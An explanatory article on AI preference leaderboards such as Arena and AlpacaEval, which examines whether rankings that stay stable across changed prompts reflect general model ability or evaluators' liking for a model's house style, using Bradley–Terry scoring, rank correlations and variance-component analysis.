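# Prompt-Invariant Leaderboard Rankings: General Ability or House Style?

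## What are preference leaderboards, and what counts as changing their questions?

A preference leaderboard ranks large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by how often an evaluator prefers one model's answer to another's. The evaluator may be a member of the public or another language model. Unlike multiple-choice exams or coding problems with an automatic check, these leaderboards have no answer key. They exist because much of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a cover letter, advice about a quarrel or a plain account of inflation, has no single right answer.

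The best known is Arena, a public website that the research organisation LMSYS opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed LMArena. On 22 November 2026, its main text board listed 427 models, based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), every major AI laboratory uses the site, and its paid evaluation service earns revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit whose lead authors work at Cohere, a company with models on the board, warned that relying so heavily on one leaderboard tempts developers to fit their models to it without making them better.

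These rankings often change little when the questions change. This property is called prompt invariance, where a "prompt" is a question put to a model. Whether it is reassuring depends on what the evaluators are responding to.

### From a vote to a score

Visitors to Arena supply all the questions. Two models, shown as "Model A" and "Model B", answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, for B, for a tile, or that both answers are bad. The site then reveals the models' names, and any vote cast after that doesn't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The site draws a new pair for the next vote. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard.

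Arena asks voters to compare two answers rather than give each a mark out of ten. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that set out the site's method, its founders Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reasoned that thousands of strangers would never share one grading standard, but anyone can say which of two answers they like better. Later evidence supports them, because voters became harder to please but went on preferring the same models. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. In the fourteen pairs with plenty of votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend through 2024.

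A raw win rate would flatter any model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also suits sports leagues. It gives every AI model one strength number, written ξ, and sets the chance that model A beats model B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two strengths. Fitting it means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, so a win over a strong opponent raises a model's estimated strength more than a win over a weak one.

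Before publishing, Arena rescales the strengths and adds 1,000, a cosmetic step that puts them in the range of chess ratings. On the chess scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so one unit of ξ comes to about 174 points (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10). With R for the published score the formula reads

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−((R_A − R_B)/400))

On the November board, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 1,527 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a far cheaper Chinese model, scores 1,436. With a 91-point lead, Gemini 4 Carbon should win about 63 in 100 votes between the two, because 1/(1 + 10^(−91/400)) is about 0.63. The same formula gives it 53 in 100 against Claude Opus 5.5, at 1,507, and 51 in 100 against the runner-up, Gemini 4 Argon, at 1,520, so one model can rank above another even when votes between them are expected to split almost evenly.

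Sampling error also makes the order uncertain. In a November 2026 table, Arena scored the leading model at 1,526 ± 10, based on only 4,273 votes, and the third at 1,511 ± 6, so the two intervals overlap by a point. Arena also publishes a "rank spread" for each model, the range from the best to the worst rank that the margins allow, and the leader's ran from 1 to 3. If those three models changed places on a fresh set of questions, sampling error alone could explain it.

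Ties are common, but the basic Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for them, so the 63% is most simply read as a share of points in which a tie gives each side half. When Arena leaves ties out, the leader's score rises from 1,526 to 1,550 and the gaps among the top models widen. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, used a longer formula with a separate term for how likely two models are to tie. Arena's standard board also has extra terms for style, so its scores compare models as if their answers matched on features such as length.

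These leaderboards are steady partly because of how they calculate ratings. LMSYS's site used Elo ratings in its first months, as its *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explained that May. Elo updates after every vote, so recent votes count more than old ones, and processing the same votes in reverse order produces a different ranking. In December 2023, LMSYS switched to Bradley–Terry, which fits all the votes at once, and reported much more stable ratings as a result.

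### Judges in place of voters

Collecting human votes takes weeks, which is too slow for a developer who wants to test a new version every day. AlpacaEval, described and revised in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), replaces the voters with an LLM judge. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo in that paper, both answer a fixed list of 805 questions. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo then reads each pair of answers, in random order, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, and the baseline would score exactly 50% against itself. Arena-Hard follows the same plan but draws its questions from Arena.

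A reward model is another kind of automatic evaluator. Developers train it on people's preferences so that it can give any answer to a question a numerical score, without a second answer for comparison. They often use Bradley–Terry for this training too, but *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that each answer is typically compared only once, while a model on Arena is compared thousands of times.

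### Measuring whether two rankings agree

The usual measure is rank correlation, a number from −1 (one list is the other upside down) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). It comes in two common versions. Suppose five models rank A, B, C, D, E on the old questions and B, C, A, D, E on the new ones. A has fallen two places, while B and C have each risen one. Spearman's version squares those moves and adds them up: 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. With n models the formula is

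ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared moves) / (n(n² − 1))

which here gives 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. Kendall's version looks at pairs. Five models make ten pairs, of which eight keep their order and two (A with B, A with C) flip, so the result is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6.

If the new order had been B, A, C, E, D, Kendall's figure would still be 0.6, but Spearman's would be 0.8 because no model moved far. A 0.8 in one paper and a 0.6 in another may therefore describe the same reordering. Neither measure accounts for the gaps in score. Swapping Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, which are seven points apart, would lower the correlation as much as swapping two neighbours a hundred points apart. A long list that runs from this year's best models down to those of 2023 will also correlate well with almost any other list that separates the very strong from the very weak.

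Dubois and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between the original AlpacaEval and Arena across 38 models. The two boards differ in both their questions and their evaluators, so this high correlation cannot isolate the effect of either.

### Four ways to change the questions

Researchers who report that a ranking survived a change of questions may have done any of four things. The example here is a request for a database query in SQL that lists every customer who has ordered nothing this year.

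*Resampling* draws a new set of questions from the same pool. For AlpacaEval, this could mean drawing 805 times at random from the 805 questions, with repeats allowed, so the SQL request might appear twice or not at all. Statisticians call this the bootstrap, and Chiang and colleagues tried it on Arena's votes as one way to get margins of error. It measures how much a ranking depends on which questions happened to be drawn. Because resampling adds no new questions, a ranking that stays the same shows only that the pool was large enough.

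*Rewording* keeps the task and changes the sentence, as in "Which customers haven't bought anything since January? Give me the SQL." The request itself has to stay the same, which is easy to get wrong. Dubois and colleagues added a line to AlpacaEval's questions that told the answering model either to be brief or to give as much detail as it could. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when told to be brief and 64.3% when told to give detail. The tasks had not changed, but a line about length is an instruction about style, so adding one is more than rewording.

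*Replacement with new questions of the same kind* would swap the SQL request for another of similar difficulty, such as one about late deliveries. Something like this happens naturally on Arena every day, because visitors keep bringing new questions. But deciding which questions are "the same kind" takes judgement, and the mix of visitors changes over time.

*Replacement with questions from another field* swaps the SQL for contract law or poetry. This is the hardest of the four changes for a ranking to survive, because it most exposes each model's particular strengths and weaknesses. An overall leaderboard can hide these. Frick and colleagues found that SQL requests make up just 0.6% of Arena prompts, so a model could be far better than the rest at SQL with little effect on its overall score. A stable ranking for SQL alone needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL questions, and they estimate that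 Arena would have to collect around a million votes in total to get them. To avoid this, they trained a language model that reads a question and predicts every model's Bradley–Terry strength on it, which in effect produces a separate leaderboard for each question.

LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that the site also added boards for eight occupational fields in November 2025. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon led both the overall board and the software and IT board, the latter by a single point (Arena, 2026). This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the software board's 3,086,586 votes make up a third of the overall total, so the two boards partly count the same votes. Comparing the software board with the law board would be a cleaner test.

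A fifth kind of change, often mistaken for one of these, is rewording the judge instructions, the text that tells an LLM judge how to compare or score answers. This leaves every question and answer as it was, so the experiment tests the evaluator. Many papers call both the questions and the judge instructions "prompts", so a claim that a ranking is "robust to prompts" could refer to either. Arena's founders deliberately gave its human voters no grading rubric, so the closest thing they have to judge instructions is the labels on the buttons.

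### Ability, house style and two kinds of blindness

If a ranking stays almost the same after several of these changes, one explanation is general ability. The better models may be better at nearly everything, just as a strong pupil tends to come near the top in both history and chemistry. This is plausible because more computing power and better training data can improve a model's code, arithmetic and prose together.

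The other explanation is house style, meaning the length, layout, tone and word choice that recur in a model's answers whatever the question. A numbered list is probably a sign of house style in a letter of condolence, but not when the user asked for one. If evaluators like long answers with headings and a warm opening line, a model that always writes that way will win votes on SQL, contract law and poetry alike. In a 2024 post on the subject, Arena imagined a model with excellent code and accurate facts but terse replies, competing with one that had less substance and better presentation. Either model could lead the board and keep its lead on new questions.

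Both explanations can be true of the same leaderboard or the same model. A preference for good presentation can be reasonable, since a reader may well get more from a clearly laid-out answer. But it is a mistake to treat a score earned by layout as a measure of knowledge or reasoning.

Rewarding house style and ignoring the question are separate failings in an evaluator. Let s(q, a) be the score that an evaluator gives to answer a on question q. Scoring is *question-blind* when it does not depend on the question, so that s(q, a) = g(a) for some function g. It is *content-blind* when it depends on the answer only through its style features, f(a), so that s(q, a) = h(q, f(a)) for some function h.

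A question-blind evaluator can still judge an answer's content. If a model answered a question about mortgage rates with an accurate, well-argued account of photosynthesis, this evaluator would give it high marks, and it would mark down an account full of errors. A content-blind evaluator might still attend closely to the question, preferring two lines for a yes-or-no query and two pages for an essay, without checking whether any of it was true. The house-style explanation in its purest form requires an evaluator that is blind to both, so that the score depends only on f(a). An evaluator that ignores the question but checks the facts would still tend to rank knowledgeable models highest, so evidence that evaluators are question-blind does not by itself show that they reward style.

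## Why can a stable ranking come from either ability or style?

A ranking repeats on new questions when the models differ in the same way on every question. That consistent difference can be in ability or in house style. Simple algebra shows how little we can learn about the mix of the two from a stable ranking.

Suppose an evaluator scores every model's answer to every question. Write the score of model m on question q as

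X(m, q) = a(m) + s(m) + i(m, q) + e(m, q)

The term a(m) is the model's general ability, as far as it affects the score, and s(m) is the evaluator's liking for its house style. Neither depends on the question. The interaction i(m, q) covers anything peculiar to that model on that question, such as a mistake on one point of contract law. The noise e(m, q) is whatever would change if the model answered again or the evaluator scored again. A term for the question's difficulty would raise or lower all the models' scores together, so it would not change their order. On a voting site, the evaluator compares two such scores and picks the higher, so the same terms determine the votes.

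Let T be the variance of a + s between models, which measures how much they differ in ability and well-liked style combined. Let E be the variance of i + e, the interactions and noise. Averaging each model's scores over n questions leaves ability and style unchanged, but the interactions and noise partly cancel, so their variance shrinks to E/n. The averages therefore have a variance of T + E/n.

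Next, take another n questions that share none with the first set. A model's two averages have only a + s in common, so their covariance is T. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, each √(T + E/n), gives the expected correlation between the two sets of scores:

r = T / (T + E/n)

With T = 1 and E = 10, lasting differences between models account for only 1/11 of the variance on a single question, so rankings from two single questions would be nearly unrelated. With two sets of ten questions, the correlation between the sets' scores is 0.50. With 500 questions in each set, the number in Arena-Hard, it is 1/1.02, or 0.98. If the scores follow a bell curve, Spearman's rank correlation is then about 0.98 and Kendall's is about 0.87.

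The formula depends on T but not on how T divides between ability and style, so the correlation is 0.98 whether T is nine tenths ability and one tenth style or the reverse. The split does affect how well the board tracks ability. If ability and style are unrelated across models, the 500-question average correlates with ability at √(Var(a) / (T + E/n)), which is 0.94 when ability makes up nine tenths of T and 0.31 when it makes up one tenth. In practice the two may well be related, because a laboratory with the money to train a very capable model can also afford to polish its answers. Their covariance then adds to T, and there is no natural way to assign it to either ability or style.

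Averaging works on real tests much as the formula predicts. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) compared rankings from part of a benchmark with rankings from the whole, across 70 benchmarks. The average Spearman correlation was 0.930 with a fifth of the questions and 0.969 with half. These figures somewhat overstate how stable the rankings are, since each subset is also part of the whole it is compared with. Even if every model were equally good and chance alone set the order, scores on half the questions would correlate with scores on all of them at √0.5, or 0.71. Separate question sets avoid this problem. *STRABLE* (2026), a paper on machine learning with tables, derives that rankings from two independent benchmarks of the same size eventually converge exponentially as the benchmarks grow. The rate depends on the pair of models hardest to tell apart.

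### New fields and closely matched models

So far, new questions have meant more of the same kind. If the questions move from SQL to contract law, each model may also carry a strength or weakness that belongs to the field. Give this field-specific part a variance of 0.5, independent from one field to the next. The correlation between 500 SQL questions and 500 law questions is then

1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.02) = 0.66

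Adding more questions barely raises the correlation between fields, because the field-specific part doesn't average out within a field. Even with unlimited questions, the correlation would not exceed 0.67. Results from two separate sets of SQL questions would correlate at 0.99, so a leaderboard can be almost perfectly repeatable within one field and still rank the models differently in another. Style could cause some of that difference, if evaluators like long answers about law but want SQL without commentary.

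The spread of the models matters just as much. With the field-specific part left out, shrinking T from 1 to 0.05, as might happen if only closely matched models remained, lowers the correlation from 0.98 to 0.71, even with the same evaluator and the same 500 questions per set. Restoring it to 0.98 would take 10,000 questions per set. Psychologists call this range restriction. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated it for a common reliability coefficient, holding the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changing only how widely the scored answers varied in quality. The coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A high correlation across a leaderboard that includes weak models from 2023 is therefore poor evidence that the order of this month's top ten would repeat.

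### Reliability and validity

The correlation r measures *reliability*, or how well a result repeats. *Validity* is whether the result measures what people take it to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) makes a similar distinction for tests of machine-learning models. If the test questions are a large, independent sample, a score supports a conclusion about new questions from the same source. A conclusion about a broader ability needs further assumptions, each with its own evidence. For a preference leaderboard, one such assumption is that s(m) is small or that it belongs in the score.

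Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, described reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. Giving the same evaluators new questions is therefore close to a reliability test, whereas using an answer key changes the method much more.

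Campbell and Fiske also asked for *discriminant validity*, which means that a measure should not track things it is not meant to measure. One of their examples came from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates. The ratings for courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but with word-association tests of the same traits at only 0.10 to 0.16. It is more likely that well-liked children got good marks for everything, which psychologists call a halo effect, than that polite children were also honest and hard-working. Leaderboards for software, law and poetry that all rely on the same voters could agree for the same reason.

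A ranking can become much more reliable without becoming much more valid. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) tested this on machine-written news summaries that human experts had also scored. Going from one LLM judge and ten articles to nine judges and fifty articles made the panel's ranking more repeatable, raising its reliability from 0.71 to 0.96. Agreement with the experts' ranking, by Kendall's measure, rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and stopped improving before the largest panels.

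An evaluator can also be stable because it fails to detect changes that matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, had seven LLM judges assess whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. The judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of edits that altered only the manner of writing, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that made a claim broader or more forceful. A judge that never changed its verdict would be even more stable. Checking for agreement with people does not fully guard against this problem, since a predictor that used only surface form matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots.

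Whether s(m) counts as contamination depends on the leaderboard's purpose. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) used the term "construct-irrelevant variance" for reliable score differences that come from something other than the quality being tested. Messick admitted that what counts as irrelevant is contentious. Skill at explaining mathematics might be a nuisance in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of broader competence that includes communication. Similarly, layout should count on a leaderboard of "answers people like" but not on one used to choose a model for its reasoning.

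### Estimating the components

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, is a way to estimate quantities such as T and E from data. The researcher first chooses what the scores should distinguish, which here is the models. Everything else that could reasonably have been different, such as the questions, the evaluators or repeated answers, is called a "facet". *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) gives the example of an investigator who wants to test writing. She lists the essay topics and raters she would accept before deciding how many of each to use. If every rater marks every essay, the analysis can split the variance in scores among writers, topics, raters and their interactions, then predict how reliable a larger or smaller test would be.

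The analysis can treat a facet as a source of error only if that facet varies. If one LLM judge scores everything, its own preferences repeat on every question and are counted in T. With several judges, the analysis can separate out the preferences on which they differ, but a preference they all share still looks like a real difference between the things they score.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrated this with simulated data in which the right answer was known. Three LLM judges, each with four wordings of the judge instructions, scored 120 short requests by language learners. Kishore gave the LLM judges a bias toward longer requests that the simulated human raters did not have. The judges' combined scores had a reliability of 0.93 and correlated with the human average at 0.88, but neither figure revealed the bias. The bias had increased the variance of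 the apparent signal, which was 1.09 for the LLM judges and 0.87 for the humans. It showed up only when Kishore compared the gap between human and LLM scores with the length of the requests.

Real measurements of these components come from designs that varied different things. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave 12 models a single creative task, thinking up uses for a plastic bottle. They put it in ten wordings and collected 100 answers per model for each wording. An automatic scorer rated originality, and the researchers also counted the ideas. The variance divided as follows, with the interaction for the number of ideas worked out here as the remainder:

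| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Wording | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model-by-wording interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated answers to the same wording | 10.6% | 33.7% |

A wording that raises every model's score equally doesn't affect the ranking, so only the last two rows count towards E. With one answer to each of five wordings, the formula gives an expected correlation of 0.90 for originality and 0.85 for the number of ideas. A leaderboard that rewarded quantity would therefore be almost as stable as one that rewarded originality, even though quantity here is largely a matter of style. The prompts didn't ask for a particular number of ideas, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 13.7 per answer while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 averaged more than 150.

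Individual models varied a lot around the averages. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second for originality under every wording, while Grok 4.1 ranked first when the request cast the model as the most creative person on the planet and fell as low as eleventh under other wordings. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the longest ideas, and longer ideas tended to score higher. It remained first after Haase and colleagues adjusted for length, so length alone did not explain its lead. Every wording concerned the same plastic bottle, so the study cannot show whether the ranking would hold on a different task. Several wordings also added advice, such as avoiding generic ideas, so they changed more than the phrasing of the request.

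In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) varied the questions and the judges. Five models answered MT-Bench ten times and held simulated mental-health support sessions from a test called MindEval, and the same five models judged all the answers. The analysis contains no estimate of T because it took each model separately, splitting the variance of its scores among questions, repeated answers, judges and a residual. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MT-Bench, the variance was 0.393 between questions and 0.427 between judges. Averaging over 80 questions cuts the question variance to 0.005, but with one judge the judge variance stays at 0.427. Some of the judge variance is leniency, which raises every model's score alike. The judges also ranked the models differently, and three different models came first on MT-Bench depending on the judge. Using all five judges evens out such differences,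 but Zhu and colleagues note that any bias common to the whole panel remains in the model's score.

Anand comes closest to measuring T on questions like those of the preference leaderboards. Nine LLM judges scored 42 set-ups (14 models, each run in three configurations) from 0 to 5. Lasting differences between set-ups made up only 4% to 5% of the variance on questions from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and 19% on questions from Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, the variance between set-ups was 0.044. The interaction of set-up with question was 0.286, and the part of that interaction that differed by judge added 0.267. Together, these two terms are more than twelve times the variance between set-ups, so the ten-to-one ratio in the worked example is realistic. Among ten leading models, lasting differences made up only 2.8% of the variance on MT-Bench because of range restriction.

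Anand also found that answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between set-ups on the public question sets. This is direct evidence that T contains something other than correctness, although some of the longer answers may have been better. The correlation between length and score almost disappeared on a special set of questions, many of which fixed the format or length of the answer.

These marks came from scoring one answer at a time. When Anand asked judges which of two answers was better, as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval do, the lasting differences rose to 36% of the variance and the judges agreed much more closely about the set-ups. This makes the ranking more reliable, but it doesn't show whether the judges agreed because they all noticed the better reasoning or because they all liked the same layout.

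### What would separate the explanations

To tell ability from style, a test must change one while keeping the other fixed, or use a method that responds to only one of them. Each of the five main ways to do this has a weakness that another can help offset.

Comparing the ranking with scores on a test marked against an answer key can help separate ability from style, because such a test gives no credit for a warm opening line. In the worked example, a 500-question preference board would correlate with an error-free test of the same ability at 0.94 if ability made up nine tenths of T, and at 0.31 if it made up one tenth. A low correlation would be strong evidence against the ability explanation, provided the test covered the skills people use the board to judge. A high correlation would be less conclusive, because capable models may also have the best-liked style.

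General ability would keep most models at roughly the same rank across fields, even on tests marked against an answer key, so agreement between two preference boards is weak evidence for either explanation. Models with uneven abilities are more informative. If a model does very well on coding tests with answer keys but poorly on legal ones, evaluators who respond to ability should rank it higher for software than for law, while evaluators who respond to its house style should rank it about the same in both.

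Perfectly removing the style term s(m) from the worked example would give an adjusted leaderboard that correlates with the original at 0.95 if style makes up a tenth of T, and at 0.34 if it makes up nine tenths. Real adjustments remove only measured features, such as length and headings, and leave tone untouched. They can also remove some of the ability signal, if capable models write longer answers because they have more to say.

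One test is to attach the models' answers to the wrong questions. If evaluators care whether the question was answered, most of the differences between models should disappear. If the ranking survived, that would suggest evaluators are ignoring the question, but they could still be rewarding accuracy as well as house style.

An experimenter can pair a plain, correct answer with a polished one that contains a mistake, so that the evaluator must choose between correctness and style. This also removes the link between ability and style that confounds comparisons among real models. However, the outcome depends on the mistake. An evaluator who would never vote for an answer that names the wrong capital of Australia may still vote for a polished proof with a gap in it.

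## How stable are preference rankings when questions or votes change?

Redrawing the questions from a large pool barely changes a ranking, as the averaging formula predicts. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), which describes a leaderboard scored by an LLM judge, drew repeated samples of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 questions, and the models ranked in the same order every time.

Rankings on smaller leaderboards are less stable. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced Arena-Hard in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They resampled the judgements on 20 leading models 100 times and counted the pairs of models whose 95% margins of error did not overlap. Arena-Hard, with 500 questions, separated 87.4% of the 190 pairs, while MT-Bench, with 80, separated 22.6%. MT-Bench's ranking still had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with Arena's, so a leaderboard can have a high rank correlation even when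 it cannot separate most pairs of models.

### New questions under the same judge

Replacing the questions is a harder test, and Li and colleagues came close to it with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. To build Arena-Hard, they had a language model check 200,000 questions from Arena for seven qualities, such as being specific and needing knowledge of a field, and kept only questions with at least six. For comparison, they drew two sets of 500 Arena questions at random, and later did the same with 250 questions from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. The figures below are Spearman correlations with Arena's human ranking.

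| Source of questions | Questions per set | Selected questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 500 | 0.95 | 0.65 and 0.73 |
| WildChat | 250 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

This seems odd, because random Arena questions resemble what Arena's voters ask more closely than a selection of hard ones does. Sampling noise doesn't explain much of the gap. The two random Arena sets still separated about 75% of the pairs of models, against 80.5% for the selected set, so the judge had fairly definite preferences on ordinary questions, but they differed from the voters'. One possible reason is that many ordinary questions are easy. If every model correctly answers who was president of the United States in 1975, the judge has little left to compare except presentation. Li and colleagues did not test that explanation. But the ranking changed between sets, which would not have happened if the judge's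 liking for each house style had determined it entirely.

GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, but the three boards use different questions. AlpacaEval consists mostly of simple instructions, Arena-Hard of difficult Arena questions, and WildBench of 1,024 challenging requests from WildChat users. The *WildBench* paper (2024) lists 14 models with scores on all three. The Spearman correlations between the boards' rankings of these models are 0.97 to 0.98, using AlpacaEval scores adjusted for answer length. Their correlations with Arena's ranking from human votes are a little lower, at 0.92 to 0.97.

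The same judge's rankings on different questions matched each other slightly better than they matched the voters' ranking. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, was ninth on all three boards but sixth among Arena's voters. The difference in agreement is small and 14 models are few, but this is what we would expect if a judge's preferences carry over from one set of questions to the next.

We know of no equivalent study for human-voted leaderboards in which similar voters judge the same models on an entirely new set of questions.

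### Agreement between leaderboards

Most published evidence compares an LLM-judged board with Arena, so both the questions and the evaluator change at once. The table below also draws on two papers that proposed their own boards, *Auto-Arena* (2024) and *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024). All AlpacaEval figures are for the length-adjusted version. The second paper's percentages imply that it compared ten models.

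| Source | Models | Board | Questions | Spearman with Arena | Kendall with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 38 | AlpacaEval | 805 | 0.98 | not reported |
| Li and colleagues | 20 | Arena-Hard | 500 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Li and colleagues | 20 | AlpacaEval | 805 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Li and colleagues | 20 | MT-Bench | 80 (two-part) | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| *WildBench* | 14 | WildBench | 1,024 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
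| *WildBench* | 14 | Arena-Hard | 500 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| *WildBench* | 14 | AlpacaEval | 805 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| *Auto-Arena* | 9 at most | Arena-Hard | 500 | 0.86 | not reported |
| *Auto-Arena* | 9 at most | AlpacaEval | 805 | 0.82 | not reported |
| *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* | 10 | AlpacaEval | 805 | 0.30 | not reported |

AlpacaEval's agreement with Arena ranges from 0.30 to 0.98 across papers, although its 805 questions stayed the same. The papers used different subsets and dates of Arena's votes, but how widely the models' scores varied probably matters more. The 14 models in *WildBench* ranged from Gemma 2B, with an Arena score of 980, to GPT-4 Turbo, with 1,251. With that gap, GPT-4 Turbo should win about 83 of 100 votes against Gemma 2B.

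Chance also has a large effect on rank correlations when few models are compared. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites a recommendation to use at least ten models, and notes that even with fifteen, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.27 when the two rankings are unrelated. With nine models it would be about 0.35. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of conversations in European languages, found a Kendall correlation of 0.60 with Arena on just five models. A random ordering of five models would reach at least that correlation about 12% of the time, so the paper is right to present the number only as a description.

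*WildBench* also ranked its 14 models by the average length of their answers, and that ranking had a correlation of only 0.38 with Arena's, so voters were not simply choosing the models that write most. House style could still have helped to produce the high correlations through a mix of layout, tone and length, because human voters and LLM judges may share some of the same tastes.

Individual models can also change places even when overall agreement is high. A version of Llama 3 8B further trained on preferences with a method called SimPO scored 44.7% on AlpacaEval, well ahead of the much larger Llama 3 70B at 34.4%. The larger model led on Arena-Hard, 41.1% to 33.8%, and also on WildBench. *WildBench* attributes the AlpacaEval result to that benchmark's choice of tasks and its judge instructions. The small model was about as good as the large one on creative and information-seeking requests,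 but worse overall on a more demanding mix.

### Reworded questions

Rewording questions has a reputation for changing model rankings. Changing the option labels from letters to numbers reversed the order of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this instability comes from how answers are marked. They gave seven models six tests with answer keys and worded each question twelve ways, varying the instructions, the option labels and how the model should reply.

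They then scored the models in two ways. The conventional method for multiple choice takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without using a written answer. The other method used an LLM judge, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's written reply, to check whether the reply matched. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average Spearman correlation between rankings from different wordings was 0.31 with the conventional method and 0.92 with the judge. The accuracy of one of the four, Gemma 2, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording with the conventional method. With the judge, the standard deviation of its accuracy was half a percentage point.

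Hua and colleagues argue that the models' answers were consistent and that rigid marking made them look erratic. Human annotators' marks support this. For each test, they marked one model's answers to 50 questions in all twelve wordings. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 was either right every time or wrong every time on 86% of the questions. Results from a mathematics test also support the argument. Its conventional marking used a program that recognised equivalent expressions, and this gave a correlation of 0.96 across wordings, the same as the LLM judge. The stability therefore cannot all come from the judge.

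Alternatively, the LLM judge may be masking real differences. It can pass a reply with the right answer even if the model ignored the requested format, which is a failure for some uses. Correctness also varied more on harder material. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the annotators found the same result across all twelve wordings for only 52% of the questions. Even with the LLM judge, the four open models' rankings on GPQA had an average correlation of only 0.50. Adding the three commercial models raised it to 0.90, which is consistent with a wider range of ability making rankings more stable.

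The first reading is convincing for ARC-Challenge, but the GPQA results show that wording can still change what closely matched models get right. Neither result applies directly to preference leaderboards. The judge in this experiment was given the correct answer, so we can't infer from its consistency how a judge without an answer key treats style.

### Reworded judge instructions

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the questions and answers the same and reworded the judge instructions. For each kind of judging, they had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of a standard set of instructions. One version might ask whether a response was understandable, another whether it was clear and easy to comprehend. People who compared the versions rated them 76 out of 100 on average for requiring the same task.

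The researchers then ranked four models under the five versions, using 100 examples per task. The average Kendall correlation between the rankings depended heavily on the task:

| What the judge assessed | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|
| General quality of everyday dialogue | 1.00 |
| Replies in a second set of dialogues, on set topics | 0.83 |
| General quality of dialogue with a set persona | 0.80 |
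| Quality of summaries | 0.64 |
| Correctness of answers about a passage | 0.18 |

On the last task, GPT-4o finished anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to last. Correctness produced the least stable order, which is surprising because it seems to depend least on taste. The four models may have answered those passage questions about equally well, in which case a few changed marks would be enough to reorder them.

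No model answered a new question, so the 0.18 isn't evidence that rankings depend on what models are asked. A judge that consistently preferred one model's style would also produce the perfect agreement on everyday dialogue, so that agreement isn't evidence that the judge was rewarding good conversation.

### Stable totals and a fragile top

A judge model can score the same answers differently even when its instructions do not change. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports three runs of one Arena-Hard judge on the same 500 coding and mathematics questions, with the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and a baseline model, o3-mini. The judge was a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from its replies. It compared each pair of answers in both orders. On a scale where 50 means the models are evenly matched, GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and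 53.5.

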